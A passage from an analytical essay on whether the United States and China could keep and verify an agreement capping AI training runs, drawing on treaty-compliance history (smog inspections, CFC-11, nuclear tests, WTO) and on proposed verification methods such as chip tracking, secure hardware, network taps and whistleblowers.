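Even the results for alliances are disputed. In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like reliable allies because they cluster in peaceful places. When they modelled political systems and surroundings together, using alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001, only the surroundings explained reliability. In *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners* (2023), they point to the NATO members nearest Russia, which rearmed heavily despite President Biden's pledge to defend every inch of their territory. If Nieman and Gibler are right, rivalry between the United States and China would make both countries' promises less reliable.

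The findings also depend on how reliability is measured. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) looked at whether allies intervened, rather than how long alliances lasted, and found democracies less reliable. They suggest that interest groups and regular changes of government weaken democracies' informal commitments in particular, and that formal commitments help democracies most. Everything the United States has promised China on AI so far is informal, and AI companies are an unusually well-organised interest group. Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument is therefore a reason to ask the United States for a treaty.

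Research on the International Monetary Fund gives the sceptics better evidence. Members can formally promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Among members that had made this promise, democracy made little or no difference to whether they kept it, but the rule of law made a large difference. Moving from a low to a high score on a scale of legal stability cut the estimated chance of a violation by 45 percentage points. That supports Dodge and Hochberg's view that law matters, though the likely reason is that investors punish countries that break their legal promises. Investors can see a currency restriction at once, but they couldn't see a secret training run, and some might approve if they found out about it.

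The same research estimated that the formal promise itself lowered the chance of a restriction from 87% to 69% for otherwise similar countries. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* explains why such comparisons can mislead. Governments may sign only when they already expect to comply, in which case the treaty doesn't change their behaviour. Researchers can correct for causes they can measure, but not easily for private intentions. If a government joined an AI agreement because it feared losing control of its own systems, its compliance would look like respect for the treaty until that fear passed.

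None of these samples looks much like an AI agreement between the United States and China. An alliance is a promise to help a friend, and leaving one is public, whereas an AI limit would be a promise to a rival not to build something valuable, which either side could break in secret. These studies therefore give little reason to be confident that the United States would keep such a promise or that China would break it.

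### What courts can enforce

Dodge and Hochberg's contrast between American law and Chinese politics is partly right. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. But American courts enforce many treaty obligations only after Congress passes a law to implement them, and Congress can override a treaty at home with a later law. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed senators' challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

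Independent courts can even stop a president from complying with an international obligation. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American authorities had arrested without properly telling them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas refused, the Supreme Court sided with Texas in 2008, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

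American courts would be more useful against companies. If Congress turned an AI limit into a statute with penalties, the government could sue a developer that broke it, and much of the evidence would become public. The developer could also sue the government and might win.

China can also enforce a treaty, but only from the top down. Wen notes that since 2018 a National Supervisory Commission has extended the Party's disciplinary reach to every public official. An official who defied a treaty that Xi wanted to keep would have good reason to fear punishment. If Xi wanted to break it, no Chinese court would stop him. An American court probably wouldn't stop a president from breaking a security treaty either, but Congress, the press and the opposition could make doing so politically damaging.

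### Whether officials and companies would obey

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would start with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Such a plan could fail in China if regulators aren't independent, local governments shield companies, laboratories evade the rules, or the national government loses interest in complying.

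China doesn't have independent regulators of this kind and is unlikely to create them. In both China and the United States, several agencies share responsibility for AI. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the ones who can give orders.

| Task | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
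| Testing frontier models | several laboratories and institutes, none in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); national laboratories for nuclear risks |
| Clearing models for release | Cyberspace Administration, through filing and security assessments | no agency; government access before release is voluntary |
| Cyber and intelligence threats | ministries of state security and public security | National Security Agency, cyber agencies |
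| Industry and infrastructure | industry ministry, state planning commission | Commerce Department |
| Negotiating abroad | foreign and commerce ministries | Treasury, State Department |

The clearest difference is in the second row. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already requires developers of large language models to pass a security assessment. An American executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before release. On paper, then, China has more of the regulatory system that an agreement would need.

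China's existing controls are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on AI development, though. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mainly regulates online content, data and algorithms, and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Its filing system covers AI services, so a company could train a very capable model without filing it, as long as it never offered the model to the public. The armed forces work through a separate chain of command. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs would have to step in well before a model's release and enter places where the CAC may have no authority. China also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in campaigns, so enforcement is strict for a while and then patchy.

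Regulators face political pressure in the United States too. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented the new order. An agreement that depended on independent regulators would have trouble in both countries. It might do better to require competent regulators and have outsiders check their work.

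### The air-pollution case

Local government is a more distinctively Chinese problem, because the central government leaves so much enforcement to provinces and cities. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person carrying out an order has reasons to want something different from the person who gave it. Local leaders win promotion by delivering growth and investment. *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping* describes how lower officials could delay carrying out instructions from above, or withhold information to keep the central government from interfering.

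China's campaign against smog shows how local officials can undermine a national policy. In 2013 the central government ordered the region around Beijing, including the steelmaking province of Hebei, to cut fine-particle pollution 25% by 2017. To protect their industries, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled air-quality monitors and delayed enforcement. In the western city of Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and a court later jailed them.

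This changed when the central government stopped relying on local reports and began sending its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The first went to Hebei around the beginning of 2016. In 2017 the environment ministry announced that it would send 5,600 inspectors to 28 cities in and around the region. By the end of that year, fine-particle pollution there had fallen by about 40% from its 2013 level, well beyond the target.

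Local officials face similar temptations with AI. Anhui province has backed the AI company iFlytek as a regional champion, and Guizhou has built much of its development strategy around data centres. A provincial government might warn a favoured company before an inspection or help it present its safety tests favourably. Central inspectors could counter this as they did in Hebei, and their job would be easier in one respect, because China has far fewer large data centres than smokestacks.

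But an AI agreement would be harder to enforce than the clean-air campaign, for two reasons. More than two years passed between the order to clean up and the first central inspections, and an AI agreement might not survive two years of cheating. The central government also had its own reasons to want clean air, since smog hung over the leaders' offices and the public was angry about it. If a province hid a training run, the central government might gain from the result and could tell foreigners, perhaps truthfully, that it hadn't known. A treaty would therefore need to hold the national government responsible for what its provinces do, whether or not it knew, and the United States would have to accept the same rule for states such as Texas.

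### Evasion by companies

A company could evade a compute threshold without any help from officials. Ten training runs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would all stay under a threshold of 10²⁵, but together they would use 9 × 10²⁵, as much as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Combining the ten smaller models might not match the results of one large run, but it might come close enough to matter. Counting each developer's total compute over a year would close this loophole, provided the company hadn't bought extra chips on the grey market.

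The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and nobody inside the company had both the independence and the technical skill to stop it. Asia Society reports that Chinese firms have also resisted early government efforts to inventory their data. The state may have similar trouble getting an honest list of their chips.

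American companies have the same motive. They are also better able to fight the government in court, and the government's access to their models rests largely on voluntary arrangements. But the US government can be forceful. It used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. Neither government has yet shown that it would use such powers to keep a promise to the other.

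### When the leadership wants compliance

Central control could make an agreement easier to carry out. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the country's financial regulation. The episode reflects poorly on the regulators' independence, but it leaves little doubt that the Chinese state can stop a very large company quickly. Many technology firms also contain Party committees, which could give the leadership a kind of access to laboratories that no American president has. In food safety, greater involvement by Party members has been associated with more transparent regulation. China's civilian nuclear industry accepts international inspections even though its regulators answer to the Party.

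Xi could also decide to join an agreement without persuading a senate. Wen concedes that personal rule can reduce the number of people able to block a reform. But it also makes officials' reports less reliable, because those who fear a purge have good reason to claim success whether or not they've achieved it. Xi has centralised power partly to stop officials from hiding things from the centre, as they have long done, but fear could easily make them hide more. The smog campaign worked because inspectors measured the air themselves instead of relying on officials' reports.

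A leadership that can make every laboratory comply with an agreement can also make them keep violations secret. So the better the Chinese state is at enforcement, the lower the risk from rogue companies and the more the agreement depends on what the leadership wants, which may change. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips at scale, which gives it a reason to value access to foreign ones. As its own industry improves, losing that access will hurt less, and F in the formula will shrink. The United States has already used up part of this leverage, since it can't threaten to withhold chips that it refuses to sell. It could offer to sell some, with controls built into the hardware, for as long as China complied.

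Either government could make its promises more believable before signing anything. China could send central inspectors to its largest data centres, as it sent them to Hebei, and publish some of what they found. The United States could make testing by CAISI compulsory and let CAISI publish again. A rival would have some reason to take both steps seriously because they would annoy powerful companies.

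## How China has kept the agreements it has joined

A foreign government deciding whether to trust such steps would also look at China's record of keeping its promises. The sceptics' third premise is that this record is poor, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on AI too. Of the eight earlier promises relevant here, China kept some and openly refused to honour one. In the best-documented violation, companies seem to have done the cheating.

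Much of the case against China comes from the US State Department's annual reports on how other countries comply with arms-control agreements. The department has intelligence that nobody else has, but it works for China's main rival and rarely publishes its evidence, so its reports are best read as one party's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that one edition offered little evidence, while the Trump administration was itself leaving arms-control agreements.

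### Nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons

China's promises about its civil nuclear plants are precise, and outsiders can check them. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1989, China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of civil facilities, and the agency chooses some to inspect. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with the nuclear material they find, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, which requires it to report more. Each year, the IAEA has concluded that the material it safeguarded in these states stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way the agreements allow.

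China may take a facility off the list, as the United States may under its own agreement, and its military plants were never on it. So China has kept a promise that restricts it little, but it dropped a related one. From the late 1990s, China and eight other countries published their stocks of civil plutonium each year. China reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016 and then stopped reporting, around the time it began building fast reactors that could make plutonium for weapons. The reporting guidelines weren't a treaty, and the Chinese government says the reactors are for electricity.

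The Chinese agencies that handle nuclear safety and safeguards are not independent. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, which licenses reactors and inspects them for safety, is part of the environment ministry. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the IAEA on safeguards, but it also promotes the nuclear industry and is tied to the agency that oversees defence production. Foreign governments don't have to rely on its reports, because IAEA inspectors make their own measurements. An AI agreement could also use international inspectors who make their own measurements.

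The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. China joined as an original member in 1997, promising never to make or hold chemical weapons, to declare past production sites and to open its chemical industry to routine inspection. It declared former production facilities, and international inspectors have since made several hundred visits. No inspection is publicly known to have found a violation. China has a strong reason to support the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945.

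The State Department has nevertheless said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. China denies having any weapons programme. Such research can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, which inspectors can't measure. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none, including the United States, has done so.

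### The nuclear test moratorium

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. It then announced a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary in July by praising China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

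Five months earlier, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, had accused China of breaking it. He said that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. China had some reason to suspect a pretext, since Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

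The public evidence is a very small seismic signal, of magnitude 2.75, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), found two tiny events twelve seconds apart and could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the signal could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images.

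DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In the rock at Lop Nur, China's test site, the likely factor is 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion there would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons, far below the 500 tons or so at which the CTBTO's network can reliably identify a test anywhere in the world. DiNanno's claim is unproven for now. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons at known test sites by comparing signals with those from past tests, so someone may yet settle the question.

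The American claims have also varied. In 2019 the State Department said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not conclude that it had broken the treaty. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the 2020 report added that China had interfered with the flow of monitoring data. The CTBTO said at the time that transmissions had stopped in 2018 but had been continuous since the end of August 2019, before the alleged test. Under Biden, the State Department was still worried about activity at Lop Nur but left out some of the earlier allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Different governments may have interpreted the same intelligence differently or used it for different purposes.

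China has almost certainly not conducted a large nuclear test since 1996, because the monitoring network would have detected it, as it detected all six of North Korea's. This restraint leaves China with far less data for maintaining and improving its weapons than the United States, which carried out more than a thousand tests. Small hidden tests would make up only part of the difference. The US National Academies judged in 2012 that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, but that better implosion designs would require larger ones.

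The treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it is in force, but the two governments may find another way to inspect. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks about China's arsenal and its compliance. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. If China agreed to let Americans into a nuclear weapons site, it would be much harder to argue that China could never let them into a data centre.

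### The banned gas that came back

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required China and every other country to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, apart from small exemptions. Governments report their own production to a UN secretariat, and by 2012 those reports showed almost no production.

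Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from its concentration in the air, without relying on the reports. About 1.7% of the CFC-11 in the air breaks down each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only about 0.85% a year, so leaks from old foam and equipment were replacing roughly half of what broke down. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, when it should have sped up as the old foam ran out.

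Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from about 54,000 to 67,000. Changes in air circulation might have accounted for up to half of the increase. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air from eastern Asia had begun to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases. Old foam would have had to start leaking CFC-11 implausibly fast to explain all this, so the most likely cause was secret production.

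UNEP (2018), the UN's environment programme, noted that within about a month, on-the-ground investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had identified eight factories in China as a primary source of the CFC-11. Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade publication, reports that the campaigners found that foam makers commonly used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

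In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced the CFC plumes using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. They report in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations were too far away to detect emissions from the rest of China well, and nobody has identified the source of the remainder.

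Emissions then fell. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these figures in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | Global emissions | Eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017, during it (global mean similar to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26%, from 2018 to 2019 alone. Eastern China accounted for about 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the decline since 2014–2017. Emissions fell before the pandemic, so lockdowns don't explain the drop.

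China says that criminals were responsible and that the state cracked down on them. In 2018 an environment ministry spokesman announced "zero tolerance" and said that China always earnestly fulfils its environmental obligations. China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), circulated to the other parties through UNEP, describes the campaign. Officials demolished three illegal plants, one of them hidden behind a seafood-processing workshop. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 each. Chemical companies offered informants rewards of up to 500,000 yuan.

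The authorities seized only 84 tons of CFC-11 from 2010 to mid-2018, according to China Daily. That is about 1% of eastern China's extra emissions in a single year. The missing raw material should also have been noticeable. NOAA's best estimate is that secret production left an extra 75,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in eastern China, mostly trapped in foam. Making that much takes at least 84,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which, according to China's report, came as a by-product from just 16 enterprises. The government did not require those enterprises to install continuous monitoring until 2019.

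This looks more like the smog problem, with companies cheating and officials not looking very hard, than a plan by the national leadership, which had little to gain from cheap foam. Hebei and Shandong were the provinces involved in both. Emissions of related chemicals indicate that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017–2018, so some of the decline may have begun before Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018. The central inspectors who arrived in 2017 to check for smog may have frightened some CFC-11 makers out of business. Montzka and colleagues credit increased enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017.

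Chinese scientists have tested other explanations for the rise in CFC-11 emissions. *Estimation of CFC-11 emissions from coal combustion in China* (Niu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) showed that burning coal releases only about 234 tonnes of the gas a year on average, far too little to account for the rise.

Later measurements of related gases are mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three stations inside China and found that the country's emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas, fell 72% between 2016 and 2024. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern China emitted substantially more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than official reports for 2020–2022 showed. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible.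 World emissions in 2023 were about five times what governments had reported for 2021, so China may not be the only country whose emissions exceed its reports.

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the CFC-11 episode the Montreal Protocol's first known substantive violation. The episode supports sceptics in that China's signature didn't stop large-scale cheating by Chinese companies. But it also shows that outsiders can detect violations, since scientists caught this one without entering China. The Chinese government then tightened enforcement rather than denying the violation. Detection took about five years, however, and relied on CFC-11 drifting across borders.

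### Missile exports and commercial hacking

China's promises in the 1990s to limit missile exports were vague at first. In 1992 it agreed to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In return, the United States lifted sanctions. The two countries then disagreed over whether the guidelines covered China's M-11 missile, which Pakistan wanted. China said the missile's range was just under 300 kilometres. American officials replied that it could fly further with a lighter warhead, and imposed new sanctions in 1993.

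In 1994 China and the United States agreed to judge missiles by what they were inherently capable of, which closed that loophole, and the United States lifted the sanctions again. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Within a year the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for helping Pakistan. China published detailed export controls and a list of restricted goods in 2002. Sales of complete missiles in the restricted class became rare, but the State Department has kept accusing Chinese firms of supplying parts and materials to Pakistan and Iran, and it imposed further sanctions over Pakistan's programme in 2024. China says it enforces its own controls and rejects the sanctions as illegal.

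Nobody inspects missile exports, so most of the evidence comes from American intelligence. The case that China broke or stretched its early promises is still fairly persuasive, because the United States repeatedly waived sanctions in exchange for new promises, which would make little sense if the old ones had worked. China's behaviour improved after the wording became precise and Chinese officials had a list of controlled exports to enforce. It improved least in sales to Pakistan, a close partner against India.

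The promise on hacking was even vaguer. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies". The agreement didn't provide for inspections or ban ordinary espionage, so a hacker who stole the design of a jet engine would break it only if the aim was to help a manufacturer rather than an air force.

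At first the promise seemed to work. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and had several possible causes. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers that May and later threatened sanctions, while Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations and pointed to American spying, including the break-in at Huawei that Edward Snowden's documents revealed. American officials say they don't pass stolen secrets to companies, but China would find that about as hard to check as the United States would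 find the same claim from China.

The improvement lasted about two years. Some of it was probably real, and some probably appeared only because hackers had become harder to catch.

### Trade rules and the South China Sea

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 with hundreds of pages of commitments. It kept most of the numerical ones, such as cutting its average tariff from 15.3% to 9.8% by 2010. Other commitments were much vaguer. China promised not to influence the commercial decisions of state-owned companies, for example, but the Communist Party has plainly continued to do so. China was also years late in reporting subsidies by its provinces.

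Other WTO members can ask a panel to review China's conduct. When China loses, it usually changes the disputed rule. In 2014 it lost a case about its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It scrapped the quotas at the start of 2015 and the export duties that May. But compliance can be very slow. After a 2012 ruling on card payments, China changed its regulations, but American Express did not get its licence until 2020, and Mastercard did not get one until 2023. A country that loses a WTO case generally owes no compensation for the years it spent breaking the rules.

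The Chinese government says it has fulfilled its commitments, and on tariffs it has. The US Trade Representative says China has a poor record because the state still directs the economy. Both are partly right, and they are mostly talking about different promises. Dodge and Hochberg's case is strongest on industrial policy, where the commitments were loose and the Chinese leadership cared most. The United States has a flawed record too, having blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019, and rejected a 2022 ruling against its steel tariffs.

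China's clearest refusal to accept a ruling under a treaty it had joined came in a dispute over the South China Sea. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and the convention provides for binding arbitration of many disputes. The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the sea, and had violated Philippine rights. China had refused to take part. It argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, which the tribunal couldn't decide, and declared the ruling "null and void".

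Satellite images show that China still occupies its artificial islands. Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but it later installed missiles there. Great powers often behave this way when a court rules against them on security. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and it has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. An AI agreement that relied on a tribunal would therefore depend on a process that neither country has accepted in serious disputes.

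### Which promises China kept

| Promise | Precision | Outside checking | Cost to China's leadership of keeping it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil nuclear safeguards | high | inspectors at selected sites | low | kept |
| Chemical weapons ban | high, except on research | inspectors at declared sites | low | no proven breach |
| Nuclear test moratorium | high | strong for large tests, weak for small | moderate | no large tests; small ones disputed |
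| CFC-11 ban | high | air measurements | low | companies broke it; emissions then fell |
| Missile exports | low, then higher | foreign intelligence | moderate; high for Pakistan | broken, then partly kept |
| WTO tariffs and specific rules | high | legal challenges | low to moderate | mostly kept, sometimes late |
| WTO limits on state direction | low | legal challenges, with difficulty | high | mostly not kept |
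| Commercial hacking | low | victims and security firms | high | kept briefly at best |
| South China Sea ruling | high | satellites and ships | very high | rejected |

National interest fits these results best. China mostly kept its promises when the leadership had to give up little to do so, and mostly broke them when it had to give up a great deal. Neither precise terms nor outside checking can explain the South China Sea case, where the ruling was clear and the whole world could see China ignore it.

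The CFC-11 case is the main exception. China's leadership had little reason to protect the foam makers, but thousands of tonnes of the banned gas still escaped every year until inspectors and scientists paid attention. A national interest in complying therefore isn't enough when companies profit from cheating, and outside checking seems to be much of the reason these emissions fell.

This way of sorting the cases can become circular, because after any broken promise it's easy to decide that the leadership must have cared a lot about whatever it refused to give up. The rare-earth case is some help here, because China showed that it valued its export limits by defending them through an appeal, yet dropped them within months of losing, when the winners could have retaliated against its exports. Foreign pressure increased what China stood to lose by cheating (F in the earlier formula) until compliance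 was the better choice. Nine rows are also too few to separate the factors properly, particularly as the precise promises tend to be the ones that required China to give up little.

The hacking agreement is the most worrying comparison for a cap on AI training. The hacking was secret and commercially valuable, its legality depended partly on intent, and the parties had not agreed how to check it. A cap could at least avoid the problem of intent by counting the computation used in training, whatever the model was for.

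The test moratorium is more encouraging. China has given up something of military value for thirty years under a treaty that isn't in force, and it has clearly kept the part that outsiders can detect. An AI cap might work similarly if training runs above some size were too big to hide. Other governments could then reasonably expect compliance above that size, but they would keep arguing about what happened below it. How much those arguments mattered would depend on what a country could gain from the smaller runs, which could be a lot more than the modest gain from small nuclear tests.

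## What outsiders could observe of AI development in a closed country

Some AI training runs are too big to hide easily, at least in 2026, which weakens Dodge and Hochberg's fourth premise, that nobody could see cheating on AI. The premise is right about trained models, since one with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte or two and fits on a pocket-sized drive. It is mostly wrong about the chips and electricity used by the largest projects. It is much more plausible for smaller projects, and technical progress makes it more so every year.

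### What inspectors would need to know

If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, inspectors would have to establish how many advanced chips each country has, where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether either country has undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each government confidentially report its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check that the reported work took place and followed the rules, and that the government left out nothing large.

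A government that wanted to cheat would only have to evade the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 40% chance of finding a secret site, the government would build a secret site, and the better check would hardly matter. Much of the technical work still concerns declared sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, does not cover hidden ones. Its author considers finding them more a political problem than a technical one.

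Outsiders already know a fair amount about how many AI chips exist, but less about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which includes only very large sites, covers just 15% of the chips.

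It is even harder for outsiders to learn what the chips are being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Such a rule would show the government who had the chips but give it only hints about what the chips were running.

### Equipment inside data centres

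Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can keep a signed record of each job's code, data and resulting model, which inspectors can compare with what the government declared. With a related feature, Confidential Computing, both sides approve a test and the chip runs it on encrypted data, so inspectors get the result without seeing the model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this feature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic.

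These features were not designed to withstand the government that owns the building, and they have a poor record against much weaker attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. In an agreement between rivals, inspectors might also distrust the company that made the chips, so China would have to disclose parts of Huawei's designs and the United States parts of Nvidia's. If the existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

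Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices that both sides can take apart and examine. They record a sample of the data passing between chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips answering users' questions mostly send and receive text, so a secret training run should produce traffic that doesn't match the declared work. Engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but the most thorough ones would require redesigning the hardware that links the chips. Taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless the inspectors have a key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) extends this approach with a method for showing that a cluster ran only what its operator declared. It leaves open how to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

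The third layer measures chips from the outside, mostly by their power use. Inspectors can estimate how much calculation a site did and check whether the declared jobs account for it. They also rerun random pieces of those jobs on computers they trust, to make sure the jobs really happened. If a fraction f of the pieces is false and inspectors rerun n of them, their chance of catching at least one is

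1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the pieces are false and 100 are rerun, the chance of catching at least one false piece is 99.4%. This assumes that a false piece always fails the rerun, but Baker and colleagues warn that a government might be able to fake results that pass.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at the same peak speed and 40% efficiency as in the earlier training example, would do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the inspectors' estimate were off by 5%, they could miss 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European Union's threshold. At a big site, power measurements could therefore rule out a very large secret training run but not a moderately large one.

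None of the three layers is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, though they found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that countries could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. All three layers also require China to let foreigners, or devices that foreigners trust, into its data centres, and neither government will want to risk exposing the secrets kept there.

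### People who could reveal a violation

A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report violations, and perhaps a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, so that the government can't easily stop a worried employee from reaching them. Many people work on a large model and could report a violation. Developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably omit the workers who build and maintain data centres.

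Unlike whistleblower programmes, interviews can expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal. Inspectors ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for conflicting answers. Both methods could start quickly and need no new technology.

Both methods would be weaker against a secret state project than against a company. An engineer who exposed one in China would risk a long prison sentence, and so would an American who leaked a classified programme. A government could also staff the project with a small, carefully vetted group, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. But the project would still need people to build the site and replace broken parts.

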